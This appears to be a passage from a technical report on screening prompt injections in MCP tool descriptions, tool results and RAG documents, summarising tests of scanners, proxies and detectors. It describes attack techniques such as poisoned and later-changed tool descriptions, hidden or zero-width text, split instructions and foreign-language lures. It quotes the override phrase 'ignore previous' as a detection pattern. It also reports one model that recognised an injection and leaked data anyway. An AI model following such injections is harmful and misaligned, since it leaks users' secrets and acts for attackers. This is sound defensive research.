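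| Tool | If the scan flags a description | If a description changes after approval |
|---|---|---|
| mcp-scan (Invariant Labs) | Reports an error and advises the user to deactivate the tool | Warns at the next scan |
| mcp-context-protector | Advises the user, who must approve every new tool in any case | Blocks the tool until the user approves it |
| Airia's gateway | Warns the administrator, who can still add the tool | Keeps sending the approved version |

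Snyk's Agent Scan also leaves the decision to the user. This matters for a company because a warning protects only the developers who read it and act on it.

### What a hash can prove

If the hashes match, the description is the same text that somebody approved. That rules out a rug pull in the text, provided the hash covers everything the model reads. A hash of the tool description alone would miss an instruction added to a parameter's description, so Shaikh and Montaruli recommend including the input schema. The server's general instructions need to be hashed too.

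Comparing hashes shows whether a tool description has changed since the user approved it, not whether it is safe. A description that was already poisoned when the user approved it will keep matching, and a corrected spelling mistake will cause a mismatch just as an injection would.

The hash also doesn't cover the code behind the tool. The parcel company could keep its description word for word while changing its program to store every customer's address, or to return injections in its tool results. A reviewer who has the code can look for such changes, but many server operators don't publish it. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that 3,007 of the 18,770 entries it examined in the official MCP registry (16%) offered a remote address but neither a package nor a link to source code.

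Checking descriptions can still be useful when a server is honest. Zhang and colleagues built a system that uses them to predict which tools will bring outside text, such as web pages, into the model's context. Across 20 widely used servers with 177 tools, it identified 94 of the 95 tools that human testers had confirmed as vulnerable to indirect injection. That figure doesn't count false alarms, but an operator could use such predictions to decide which tool results most need screening.

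### A test across twelve frameworks

Developers often build agents with a framework, a library that handles the exchange between the model and its tools. A framework receives tool descriptions before the model does, so it could check them for every application built on it. In a paper for a November 2026 security workshop, Shaikh and Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace tested whether any framework does this.

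Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 11 frameworks and a baseline, OpenAI's API without a framework, for a total of 9,720 combinations. In each run, the agent received a harmless task and had access to two MCP servers. The legitimate server could read and write files and send web requests, and the malicious one supplied the poisoned text. They also planted a secret in the agent's files and set up a web server to record anything the agent sent to the attacker's address.

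Attacks succeeded in 2,113 runs, or 22.9% of those that produced a verdict. In 255 of these (12.1% of the successes), the attacker's web server received the secret, so theft was confirmed in about 2.8% of all runs with a verdict. In another 487 (23.0%), the web server received a request without the secret. In the remaining 1,371 (64.9%), the agent made a tool call that served the attack, but nothing reached the web server. Most of these calls went to tools on the malicious MCP server, which recorded them without sending anything on. An attacker who ran that server would already have had the contents of the calls, so many of these runs would have done harm outside the test.

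A second complete run gave an overall rate within 0.1 percentage points of the first, and Shaikh and Montaruli checked 1,259 transcripts by hand. The overall rate includes some scenarios that put the attack in tool results or other fields instead of tool descriptions. In the 26 scenarios they classed as direct tool poisoning, the success rate was 27.2%.

Shaikh and Montaruli also read the frameworks' code and found no intentional check of descriptions in any of them. The test results are consistent with this, as attacks succeeded in 25.3% of the baseline runs and at rates between 23.4% and 26.1% in eight frameworks. These averages hide some variation, since Llama 4 Maverick's rate differed by up to 36.5 percentage points between these nine setups.

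Three frameworks fell outside that range, for reasons unrelated to checking descriptions. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, does not allow two tools to share a name, which blocked 14 scenarios where the malicious server copied a legitimate tool's name. AG2, at 4.6%, rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks required, although the models still generated them. In smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, the rate rose to 34.4%.

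### Differences between models

The choice of model made far more difference than the choice of framework.

| Attack success rate | Models |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | Claude Fable 5 (0.4%), Claude Opus 4.8 (1.5%), Claude Sonnet 5 (1.9%), DeepSeek-R1 (3.6%), Gemma 3 27B (4.1%) |
| 12% to 15% | GPT-5.5 (12.4%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (12.5%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (14.5%) |
| 21% to 30% | Mistral Large 2 (21.6%), GLM-5 (24.3%), Llama 4 Scout (28.1%), Qwen3-Next-80B (29.8%) |
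| 34% to 50% | Ministral 3 14B (34.3%), GPT-OSS-120B (38.1%), Mistral Large 3 (43.7%), DeepSeek-V3.2 (44.0%), Llama 4 Maverick (44.1%), Amazon Nova Pro (49.7%) |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor. Opus 4.8 refused explicitly in 223 runs and cited the poisoned description as the reason. But in four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway.

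These results weaken the case for checking descriptions if a company uses one of the most resistant models. The case is much stronger if it runs a cheaper model with a rate of 30% or 40%. Even the low rates may not hold against new attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli based their scenarios on published techniques and used the same ones for every model, so some models may have seen similar attacks in training. They also didn't measure how well the agents did their tasks without an attack, so some of the lower rates, such as Gemma's, might partly reflect poor tool use.

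### What a pattern scanner missed

Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner to see how much a framework could achieve with simple rules. It flagged descriptions that contained instruction patterns (such as a command followed by a tool name or web address), contained encoded text, or exceeded 500 characters. They ran it on the descriptions from the 45 scenarios and on 125 harmless ones from ten public servers.

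The scanner rejected 20 scenarios (44.4%) and flagged 9 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Its instruction patterns caught all 20 scenarios. The check for encoded text looked for Base64 and hexadecimal, but the attacks used ROT13, a letter-substitution code. The length check caught two scenarios that the patterns had already found.

In some of the 25 missed scenarios, the injection was outside the description, for example in a tool result. In others, it was worded as a company policy, written in another language, built around a file path or made with invisible characters. Missing the foreign-language attacks was serious, since descriptions with Chinese or German text about a supposed compliance requirement succeeded in 66.0% of runs. The invisible-character (Unicode) attack mattered less because it failed in all 209 runs with a verdict.

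Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool on the same server, for instance to recommend it as a replacement. Tool descriptions exist to influence which tool the model chooses, so a harmless one can look a lot like an injection. mcp-scan has a narrower rule, which flags descriptions that name another server's tools. It should avoid these false alarms, but it would miss a malicious server that refers only to its own tools.

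The test used only 125 harmless descriptions, so the true false-positive rate could be between about 4% and 13%. At the measured rate of 7.2%, a server with 40 tools would produce about three false alarms. That is manageable if somebody reviews the tools once at installation, but the same rate on every message at the gateway would be intolerable. Shaikh and Montaruli tested only pattern rules, and a trained classifier or a judge might do better or worse. They recommend combining the scanner with change detection and checks on tool results.

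### Why vendors rejected the reports

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five vulnerability reports to four organisations, all of which rejected them. In response to a report on rug pulls, the maintainers of the MCP software development kit said that the protection lies in the host's review of tool calls. LangChain, the most downloaded framework in the study, replied that its library should pass on descriptions exactly as it receives them: "This is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". It rejected a second report, about tool inputs that bypassed a format check, saying the software was working as intended.

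Microsoft responded about AutoGen, a framework related to AG2 that was not tested. It argued that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, which makes Haystack, likewise expects users to vet outside servers as they would any other outside service, but agreed to explain this more clearly in its documentation.

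Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that nobody at any layer accepts responsibility. The vendors' position is more reasonable for local servers, because a malicious program on the user's machine can often steal files without needing a model to do it. Reviewing tool calls could also stop some shadowing attacks, if the host showed the full input and the user noticed the wrong recipient.

But neither answer deals well with a remote server that changes its descriptions after approval. The parcel company's server can't run code on the retailer's machines, so the text it returns is its main way of influencing the assistant. The retailer may trust the server with delivery queries without letting it write instructions for the refund tool.

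## The case for screening MCP tool results

Approving the parcel company's tool descriptions gives the retailer no control over what the tools return. Each call returns new text, so the retailer has no approved version to compare it with. A trustworthy server can also return injected instructions, as with the outside seller's product name.

Tool results are convenient to screen. An order record, for example, reaches the host as one reply from a known tool on a known server. It often fits in a 512-token window, and a detector has to read it only once, whereas an LLM gateway receives it again with every later request. An operator who knows the source can set a strict threshold for web searches and skip screening for a tool that returns only delivery dates. Since the model hasn't read the result yet, the host can also remove or clean that one item without refusing the whole request.

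### Three hooks on one tools/call

When the model calls a tool to look up the router order, the host sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, here the order number. This exchange has three hooks, places where a program can call a detector before or after a step. The detector can run in the server before it sends the reply, in a proxy that relays the reply, or in the host before it adds the record to the context.

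| Hook | Who controls it | Knows the user's request? | Knows the tool's name? | Knows other servers' results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the server | Whoever runs the server | No, only the call's arguments | Yes | No |
| Proxy | The company that installs it | Only if the host passes it on | Yes, by matching the reply to the call | Only from servers it also relays |
| Host application | The application's developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

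A check inside the parcel company's server can't protect the retailer from the parcel company. The company could switch the check off, alter the record after the check has run, or claim to have a check when it has none. In each case, the retailer would receive a normal-looking reply. An attacker who takes over the server could do the same things.

Such a check is still useful on an honest server that passes on other people's text. The retailer's order server can record which field a seller typed and which the billing system filled in, information that later hooks usually lack. It can then screen only the product name, or cut it to 80 characters. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026), which sorts MCP risks by whether the server, a gateway or the protocol should handle them, treats deterministic controls as more reliable than those that depend on a language model's behaviour. By that standard,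 the length limit is more reliable than a language model that judges the name.

*MCP-DPT* (2026) recommends placing the primary defence at the earliest layer that can enforce it, with a later layer as a fallback. The retailer's order server is the earliest layer for the seller's product name. The retailer doesn't control the parcel company's server, so the earliest layer for anything that server returns is the proxy or the host.

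Some proxies relay several kinds of traffic. *MCPXKIT* (2025) describes a gateway from Invariant Labs that sits between agents, models and MCP servers. It also describes MCP Guardian, which adds access control, logging and pattern rules to MCP traffic. A gateway that relays both model and MCP traffic receives the order record twice, first by itself in the reply from a known server and then with the customer's question in the next request to the model. A judge could use both copies, but only if the gateway can match the MCP call to the right conversation.

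The host already has all this information, but a company can use that hook only if it can add code to the host. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that let outside code inspect and stop their steps from opaque ones, such as a third-party service that only accepts requests and returns answers. Agents built with OpenAI's or Google's development kits belong to the first group. If the retailer bought its assistant as an opaque service, it could check the final answer, but by then the assistant might already have issued a refund.

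### A detector in the agent's own loop

The simplest design runs one detector on every result. MAS-Guard does this with A-Guard, which intercepts an agent's inputs, tool calls, tool results and answers. For tool results, A-Guard prompts a 26-billion-parameter model to look for injected instructions. Another check, similar to Cygnal's at the gateway, tests whether the user's request supports a tool call that would change something.

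Kachuee and colleagues tested A-Guard on agents running GPT-5.6 Terra. On Agent Security Bench, which includes injections in tool results, it cut the attack success rate from 44.6% to 15.0%. On OverThink, where planted text makes the model waste effort on decoy problems, the rate fell from 34.5% to zero. On ACIArena, where attacks spread between cooperating agents, the rate hardly changed (24.0% to 23.8%). A-Guard's checks ran together in these tests, so the results don't show how much the tool-result detector contributed. The full system also maintained the agents' performance on harmless tasks, but Kachuee and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks the agents completed while under attack.

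### MCP-Guard's three stages

Prompting a large model for every result is slow, so some designs run faster checks first. *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a proxy with three stages.

1. Pattern rules look for signs such as paths to credential files, shell commands and phrases like "ignore previous". A match that indicates high risk ends the process, and the proxy rejects the text.
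2. A trained classifier reads whatever is left and returns the probability that it is malicious.
3. A language model acts as arbiter and answers "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". If it is unsure, the proxy goes back to the classifier's probability and rejects the text if that exceeds a threshold, for instance 0.45.

Later stages can catch an attack that the first-stage rules miss, but they can't reverse a false alarm. Xing and colleagues therefore tuned the rules to raise few false alarms, even though this meant missing most attacks. They tested the system on about 430 attacks and 620 harmless texts. They don't report false-positive rates, but the rates in the table follow from their other figures.

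| Stages | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 38.9% | 0.6% | 2 ms |
| Patterns and classifier | 94.0% | 2.7% | 49 ms |
| All three, with GPT-4o mini as arbiter | 99.5% | 6.4% | 506 ms |
| All three, with Llama 2 13B as arbiter | 98.4% | 41.7% | 233 ms |

With GPT-4o mini as the arbiter, the system caught 24 more attacks than the first two stages alone and raised 23 more false alarms. Two in five texts in the test were attacks. In live traffic, where attacks are rarer, adding the arbiter would more than double the false alarms and catch only a few extra attacks. A weak arbiter can ruin the system, as happened with Llama 2.

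These findings may not carry over to tool results. The harmless texts were all tool descriptions, and the arbiter's prompt also referred to a "tool description". Tool results such as order records, emails and web pages vary much more. The first stage is also weak against rewording. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the pattern rules of his own open-source detector on three public benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of indirect injections without such wording.

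### Extracting only the fields the agent needs

A host can also pass on only the data the assistant needs, without having to decide whether a result contains an injection. To arrange the return, the assistant needs only a date, a price and the product name from the record. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) built a defence on this idea in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*.

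Before a tool call, the ParseData module prompts a language model to specify the expected data, its format and the limits on its values. For example, a date might have to follow the pattern YYYY-MM-DD, and an age might have to be between 0 and 120. When the result arrives, the model extracts the data that meets these conditions, and the agent receives only that data.

This doesn't work well when the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarise. A second module, CheckTool, handles those cases by giving the text to a model and checking whether the model tries to call a tool. If the model does, the host can reject the text or ask the model to delete the passage that triggered the call.

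Yu and colleagues tested the defence on AgentDojo. The table shows their results for agents running gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, under the strongest of three standard attacks.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 56.3% | 26.5% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 39.2% | 31.4% | 4.1% |
| ParseData, then CheckTool | 48.5% | 52.4% | 0.5% |

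Extraction did better than the detector on all three measures, but the agent still completed about a fifth fewer harmless tasks than it would have without it. With Qwen3-32B, completed tasks fell from 83.5% to 45.4%. CheckTool caused much of that loss by mistaking ordinary data for a trigger and deleting information the agent needed. With ParseData alone, the agent completed 63.9% of tasks, or 72.2% when ParseData could also read the full conversation, which is a reason to run it in the host. For the other two models, however, including the full conversation made the results worse.

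ParseData has to read the attacker's text to extract data, and Yu and colleagues tested it only against fixed attacks that weren't written to fool it. They also acknowledge that a false value in the right format will get through. If a tool returns the attacker's email address as the doctor's, the agent will send the doctor's payment to the attacker. The parcel company could report that a router has come back when it hasn't, and the assistant might issue a refund. A detector would probably miss this too, because the record contains false data but no instruction.

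### The audit of CASCADE

Published results for layered defences depend on choices that developers often don't state. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) showed this in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* by auditing their own system, CASCADE, which combines pattern rules, a comparison with known examples and an optional review by a language model. The first version of their paper, from April 2026, presented the results of a rule engine as those of the whole system. For the audit, they examined individual decisions from August runs on 5,000 texts, of which 3,479 were attacks.

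CASCADE can allow a text, deny it or refer it to a person. In a run without the optional review, it denied 51 texts and referred 3,424, or 68.5% of the total. If referrals count as detections, CASCADE caught 94.8% of attacks in that run, with a false-positive rate of 11.7%. If only denials count, it caught 0.8%, with a false-positive rate of 1.5%.

Even the 51 denials didn't happen the way the documentation described. The normal denial rule produced 24 of them and worked only during the first 48 requests, while the system was still adjusting its thresholds. The other 27 came from a filter meant for outgoing responses, which ran by mistake on the first 100 characters of the input. That filter reacted mainly to words such as "password", and 23 of the 27 texts it denied were harmless, including a question about resetting a forgotten password.

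The way the test set was built also had a large effect. About two thirds of the texts were copies of other texts, each placed inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitate an exchange with a tool. Four wrappers appeared only around attacks and contained suspicious phrases of their own, such as "hidden instruction", while the fifth appeared only around harmless texts. A rule that only recognised the four attack wrappers would have caught 72.8% of all attacks with no false alarms. CASCADE's separate rule engine, with 93 patterns, caught 61.1%.

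Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then compared CASCADE's decisions on the same text with and without a wrapper. It flagged 21.2% of the harmless texts without the wrapper and 3.2% with it. The wrapper raised attack detection from 86.0% to 98.0%. On distinct texts without wrappers, CASCADE caught 85.8% of attacks and had a false-positive rate of 21.1%, nearly twice the original rate.

Duplicates made up 27% of the test set, but removing them changed the detection and false-positive rates by less than a percentage point. Overlap with CASCADE's reference examples was a bigger problem because 412 of its 561 distinct examples also appeared word for word in the test set. Among attacks without wrappers, CASCADE caught 92.4% of those that were also reference examples and 83.2% of the others.

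The test set contains no real tool results, so the retailer can't predict from even the corrected figures how CASCADE would handle an order record. The figures are still a reason to ask any vendor how many texts went to a human and how the testers made their harmless examples.

### Agents with result filters in AgentDyn

Tests on labelled texts also don't measure what happens to the agent's task after a detector flags something. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and 560 combinations of a task and an attack. Unlike most earlier benchmarks, it also includes outside text with instructions the agent must follow to finish its task, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first.

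They ran three detectors as filters that discard any tool result they flag. These are the results for agents running GPT-4o.

| Filter | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |

ProtectAI and PIGuard nearly eliminated successful attacks, but they also stopped the agent from working. Li and colleagues found that the two detectors couldn't distinguish useful instructions from malicious ones. The low attack rates don't show that detection was accurate, because an agent that loses most of its tool results can't do much for an attacker either.

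Without an attack, Prompt Guard 2 did not reduce the share of tasks the agent completed. The share rose from 53.3% to 60.0%, but that is a difference of only four tasks and may be chance. Under attack, Prompt Guard 2 lowered the attack success rate by about 11 percentage points and the share of completed tasks by about 35 points. When it did recognise an injection, it discarded the whole tool result, including information the agent needed. The pattern was similar with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where completed tasks fell from 55.4% to 27.7% and successful attacks from 11.9% to 8.2%.

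Li and colleagues chose these old models because newer ones have probably seen this standard attack in training, and they concede that their attacks are weak against the latest models. A newer model would need a filter less but would lose just as much information to false alarms. This test doesn't show how the detectors compare on tool results in general, and a different threshold might have produced a better balance here.

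### What a flagged result costs

Removing a flagged result is easy to program, but it does the most harm when the agent can't do without that result, as with the order record. A dishonest seller could exploit this by choosing a product name that triggers the detector, so that the assistant can't process returns of his goods. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of steps in a task, as it does with the number of segments in a document. AgentDyn's tasks take about seven steps on average. With one result per step, independent errors and a 1% false-positive rate, about 7% of harmless tasks would lose at least one result.

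The host can reduce the loss by removing only the suspicious part. A classifier that returns one score for the whole record doesn't show where the injection is, but the host could score each field separately and drop only the product name. The date and price would often be enough to arrange the return.

A notice in place of the result at least tells the agent why the data is missing. The agent can then try another tool or explain the problem to the customer, instead of treating the order as nonexistent. MAS-Guard has a softer response called "reflect", which resembles the advisory action LiteLLM offers with Lakera's detector. The agent keeps the data and gets feedback about the suspected violation, but it also reads the injection.

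MAS-Guard can also pause and ask the user to confirm. That may work for a programmer watching an agent, but a customer who wants to return a router can't judge whether an order record contains an injection, so the retailer would need an employee to check. CASCADE, without its review model, referred 155 of the 1,521 harmless texts in the audit, or about 10%. At that rate, an assistant that reads 10,000 harmless results a day would send about 1,000 of them to a person. If each took a minute, that would be nearly 17 hours of work a day.

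A language model can do some of this work. CASCADE's optional language-model reviewer checked about a third of the texts in the audit, at 2.5 seconds each, and changed 1,492 referrals to denials, 49 of them wrongly. It also classified 90 referred texts as harmless, 57 of them correctly, but CASCADE's rules didn't allow it to release any.

Having employees review the assistant's actions instead of the text it reads would probably require fewer people. The assistant reads tool results far more often than it issues refunds, and an employee can judge an unexpected refund more easily than an odd product name.

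## The case for vetting documents in retrieval-augmented generation

A page of the router manual, unlike an order record, stays the same for months and turns up in answers to many customers, so the retailer can check it before anyone asks a question. The retailer can instead wait and check only the passages that a search returns.

### From a forum thread to a prompt

*Confundo* (2026) divides a RAG system's work into an ingestion phase, which runs when someone adds a document, and a serving phase, which runs when someone asks a question. In the retailer's pipeline, steps 1 to 4 are ingestion and steps 5 and 6 are serving.

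1. A program fetches the documents. The manuals come from the retailer's file server and the forum threads from the public web.
2. A parser extracts the text from each PDF, Word file or web page and discards most of the layout.
3. The pipeline splits the text into chunks, often a few hundred words long.
4. It stores each chunk with an index entry, which may be a count of the chunk's words, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, or both.
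5. When a customer asks a question, the search retrieves the chunks that match it best, for example the top ten.
6. The application assembles the question and the chunks into a prompt.

An ingestion detector runs before step 4 and can read the original file, the parsed text or the chunks. A retrieval detector runs between steps 5 and 6. The LLM gateway receives the chunks only after step 6, often merged with the customer's question.

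*TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a filter that can run at either point and claims that it makes the same decisions at both. This is true if the filter reads each chunk on its own and neither the chunk nor the filter changes in between. The arguments for choosing one point over the other come from cases where these conditions don't hold.

### The advantages of screening at ingestion

At ingestion, the detector can use the whole document, its formatting and its source. The retailer can set thresholds by source, as with tool results, or hold back posts from accounts created that day. A detector at retrieval can use the source only if the pipeline saved it with each chunk. Sometimes there is no reliable information about the source to save. *SearchInject* (2026), which tests a filter on search results, assumes that the defender doesn't know who really owns a page.

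Ingestion screening also runs once per document and adds no delay to a query. In *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026) tested Kev-4B, an open model that scores fixed questions about a text without writing an answer. It took 76 milliseconds per passage on one graphics processor and cost about $0.015 per 1,000 passages. At that rate, screening a million chunks would take 21 hours and cost $15. The slowest judge in the same test, a 70-billion-parameter model, would take 13 days if the checks ran one after another, and cost about $150. Both are affordable as a one-off expense. At retrieval, ten sequential checks would delay every answer by 0.8 seconds with Kev-4B and 11.5 seconds with the judge. Running them in parallel would shorten the delay, but the retailer still has more choice of detector at ingestion.

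No customer is waiting at this stage, so the retailer can also have an employee review whatever the detector flags. Documents rejected here also can't affect other applications that search the same document store.

### The advantages of screening at retrieval

A company that starts screening today may already have years of documents in its store. *DenialRAG* (2026) tests only defences that work after retrieval or while the model writes its answer, because it assumes that the attacker's document is already in the collection. The retailer could rescan its old documents, but it can't do that with live sources. If the assistant searches the web while answering, the search company has ingested the page, and the retailer first receives it at retrieval.

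A retrieval detector can also use the customer's question. A judge may flag a passage about refunds as irrelevant to a question about a blinking light. *MINE* (2026) uses the question to select the most relevant spans of retrieved text and passes only those to the model, without trying to detect attacks. An attacker can respond by writing the injection on the same subject as the expected question, which also makes the document more likely to be retrieved.

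Finally, many stored chunks are never retrieved, so screening at retrieval avoids the work of checking them. Retrieval also stopped roughly a fifth of the attacks tested in *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), because the inserted text changed how well the document matched the query. Attacks that a language model had optimised were the most likely to survive, so an operator can't rely on the search to stop a careful attacker.

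### Text that only the parser reads

A person reviewing a document sees the displayed page, but the model receives the text a parser extracts from the file. Attackers hide instructions in text that the parser extracts but the page doesn't show. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes several ways to do this in a PDF, such as placing text outside the visible area of the page. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) cites earlier work on manipulated fonts, which make a page display one set of characters while the parser extracts another. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) hid a false claim about a security certification in Word files by formatting the text as invisible, and two common extraction tools output the claim as an ordinary part of the report.

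A detector that reads the parsed text receives the hidden sentence but no evidence that somebody hid it, which is the best clue. It can also miss the sentence if it uses a different parser from the application. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* found that extractors for Word files drop footers, footnotes and text boxes. If the scanner's parser skips footers and the application's parser reads them, an injection in a footer reaches the model unscreened. The retailer should therefore scan the output of the same parser that feeds its store.

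Another option is to remove hidden text without judging whether it is malicious. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) tested this on 6,200 pages that imitate social media, with instructions hidden in five ways. Removing hidden elements and risky attributes cut the average attack success rate from 24.9% to 13.1%. The rate fell to 4.7% when they also added Unicode normalisation (which strips invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters) and a prompt that required a citation for every sentence. Removing the hidden elements added 31 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second.

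Ghadamyari and Habibi built a similar test with 1,000 questions and nine places to put the instruction, including in plain sight. They then added Kev at the retrieval step, where it read each page's HTML and dropped any page that scored above 0.5. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, the model that wrote the answers.

| Place of the instruction | No cleaning or detector | Cleaning and citation prompt | The same, plus Kev |
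|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden span | 26% | 0% | 1% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Image description | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Visible text | 43% | 42% | 25% |
| Code block | 25% | 23% | 9% |
| Look-alike letters | 20% | 18% | 9% |
| Zero-width characters | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| All nine places | 27.9% | 13.6% | 5.7% |

Cleaning nearly eliminated the attacks that relied on hidden HTML but did almost nothing about visible instructions, which need a detector. It also made one attack much more successful, because zero-width characters between the letters had garbled the instruction for both the model and a filter, and normalisation made it readable again. Guo and Wei found the opposite, with normalisation alone reducing this attack's success rate from 23.2% to 7.8%. Whichever result is more typical, the detector should read the normalised text, because that is what the model receives.

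Kev wrongly dropped 4 of 186 harmless pages that contained instructions for human readers (2.2%). Those pages came from only eight templates, so the rate could be very different for real manuals. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 cut attack success to 2.9% but raised the false-positive rate to 27.4%. Llama 3.1 8B is an old model, and a current one might ignore many of the injected instructions on its own. Size alone didn't help, though. Without the defences, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 followed more of them (57.4%).

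Kev separated attacks from other passages better with HTML than with plain text. Given one attack and one other passage at random, it scored the attack higher 94% of the time with HTML and 87% with plain text. Ghadamyari and Habibi caution that the HTML also covered more of the page than a single chunk, which may explain part of the difference. An ingestion detector always has the original HTML, but a retrieval detector has it only if the pipeline kept a copy.

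### Instructions cut in two

Suppose a forum post contains a long instruction to the assistant, and the pipeline splits the post in the middle of it. One chunk ends with "When anyone asks about returning this router," and the next begins with "give them the following address." The detector checks each chunk separately, and each could pass for ordinary advice between customers. The model receives the full instruction only if the search returns both chunks, which the application then puts in the same prompt.

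Overlapping chunks reduce this risk. In Ghadamyari and Habibi's setup, neighbouring chunks of 512 words share 128 words, so any instruction of up to 128 words appears complete in at least one chunk. But the search may not return that chunk. A retrieval detector can also score the ten chunks together after scoring them separately, if its input window is long enough.

An ingestion detector can read the document before the pipeline splits it, but a detector with a 512-token window has to split longer documents again, at its own boundaries. Detectors with longer windows may do worse on longer text. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that PIGuard reduced attack success from 22% to 6% on AgentDojo, but only from 86% to 80% when the attacker put a direct instruction in a long government report. The two tests differed in more than length, however, and gpt-oss-safeguard, a larger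 model that follows a written policy, did better on the reports, reducing the rate to 23%.

Splitting documents into chunks offers no protection by itself. When Guo and Wei varied the chunk size between 256 and 768, the attack success rate changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

### Edited documents and old verdicts

A scan at ingestion covers only one version of a document, checked by one version of the detector. If a forum member edits her post after the scan, the assistant keeps using the stored text that passed. But the edit can reach the assistant unscanned if the pipeline refreshes its copy without running the detector again, or if it stores only a summary and a link and fetches the live page when a customer asks. An attacker could post helpful advice, wait until the retailer's next crawl has accepted it, and then add the injection. Comparing hashes, as mcp-scan does for tool descriptions,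 would catch the change. Because forum threads change with every reply, a mismatch should trigger a new scan instead of a warning to a person.

The second kind of ageing is harder to notice. An injection that last year's detector missed stays in the store marked clean, even if this year's version would catch it. A detector that runs at retrieval always checks the current text with the current version. To match this at ingestion, the retailer has to rescan everything after each upgrade, which costs about $15 per million chunks with a model like Kev.

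The application could also store each verdict with a hash of the chunk and the detector's version number, then run the detector at retrieval only if either had changed. Most queries would then have no added delay, and after a detector update, the application would recheck old documents the next time it retrieved them.

### What a 1% false-positive rate costs

If the store contains a million harmless chunks, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% discards 10,000 of them at ingestion. If the detector instead screens ten harmless chunks per query at retrieval, and its errors are independent, about 9.6% of queries lose at least one chunk (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

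The two figures largely describe the same errors, although the first sounds like a permanent loss and the second like a constant nuisance. A detector that gives the same text the same score will reject the same chunks at ingestion and after retrieval. If the pipeline discarded a chunk at ingestion, the search returns the eleventh-best match in its place and the model still gets ten chunks, but if the detector drops it after retrieval, the model gets nine unless the application retrieved spares.

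Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. Manuals are full of commands ("hold the button for ten seconds and ignore the red light"), and a detector that reacts to commands will flag manuals more often than price lists. The losses would then be concentrated in fewer queries. If all ten chunks for a setup question resembled the pages on which Kev had its 2.2% error rate, about 20% of such questions would lose at least one chunk.

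Discarding whole documents removes far more text than discarding only the flagged chunks. Suppose the million chunks come from 50,000 documents of twenty chunks each, and one flagged chunk is enough to reject a document. About 18% of the documents, or some 9,100, would be rejected, removing 182,000 chunks. The retailer should therefore drop single chunks, or hold a flagged document until an employee has checked the flagged passage. Reviewing 10,000 chunks at a minute each would take 167 hours, roughly a month's work for one person. That is a lot of work, but it is done only once, whereas screening tool results keeps producing alarms.

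### False content without instructions

An attacker can mislead customers without giving the model any instructions. He can post on the forum that the retailer accepts returns for 90 days when the real limit is 30. The assistant may repeat this because it is supposed to answer from the documents it finds.

An injection detector looks for text that tries to direct the model, but "returns are accepted for 90 days" gives no instructions. The true version of that sentence differs from the false one only in the number, so a program would need to know the retailer's policy or compare the post with a source it trusts to tell them apart. *CleanBase* (2026) tested general injection detectors on malicious documents in RAG databases and found them of limited use because they judge each document in isolation and often depend on explicit instructions, which the document may not contain.

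Other defences address false content by comparing passages with one another. *DenialRAG* lists one that groups the retrieved passages and removes those that don't fit with the rest, and another that has the model answer from separate groups of passages and takes a vote. Both can fail when the attacker's post is the only document on the subject. For questions about its own rules, the retailer can more simply answer only from documents it wrote.

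### The same detector at both points

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the same injection detector on the same documents at both ingestion and retrieval under equal conditions. Researchers tend to test each defence at a single stage. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) sorts defences against poisoned documents by stage. It places trained injection filters after retrieval, while its offline group consists of methods such as duplicate detection and source reliability scores.

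*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It studies documents that make a model refuse harmless questions, which would stop a support assistant from answering on chosen subjects. The paper's own documents contain no instructions. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 refused questions it could otherwise answer, with Meta's first Prompt Guard model as the detector.

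| Question set | No screening | Screening at ingestion | Screening at retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 76.3% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| MS MARCO | 68.5% | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| HotpotQA | 94.5% | 76.0% | 83.1% |

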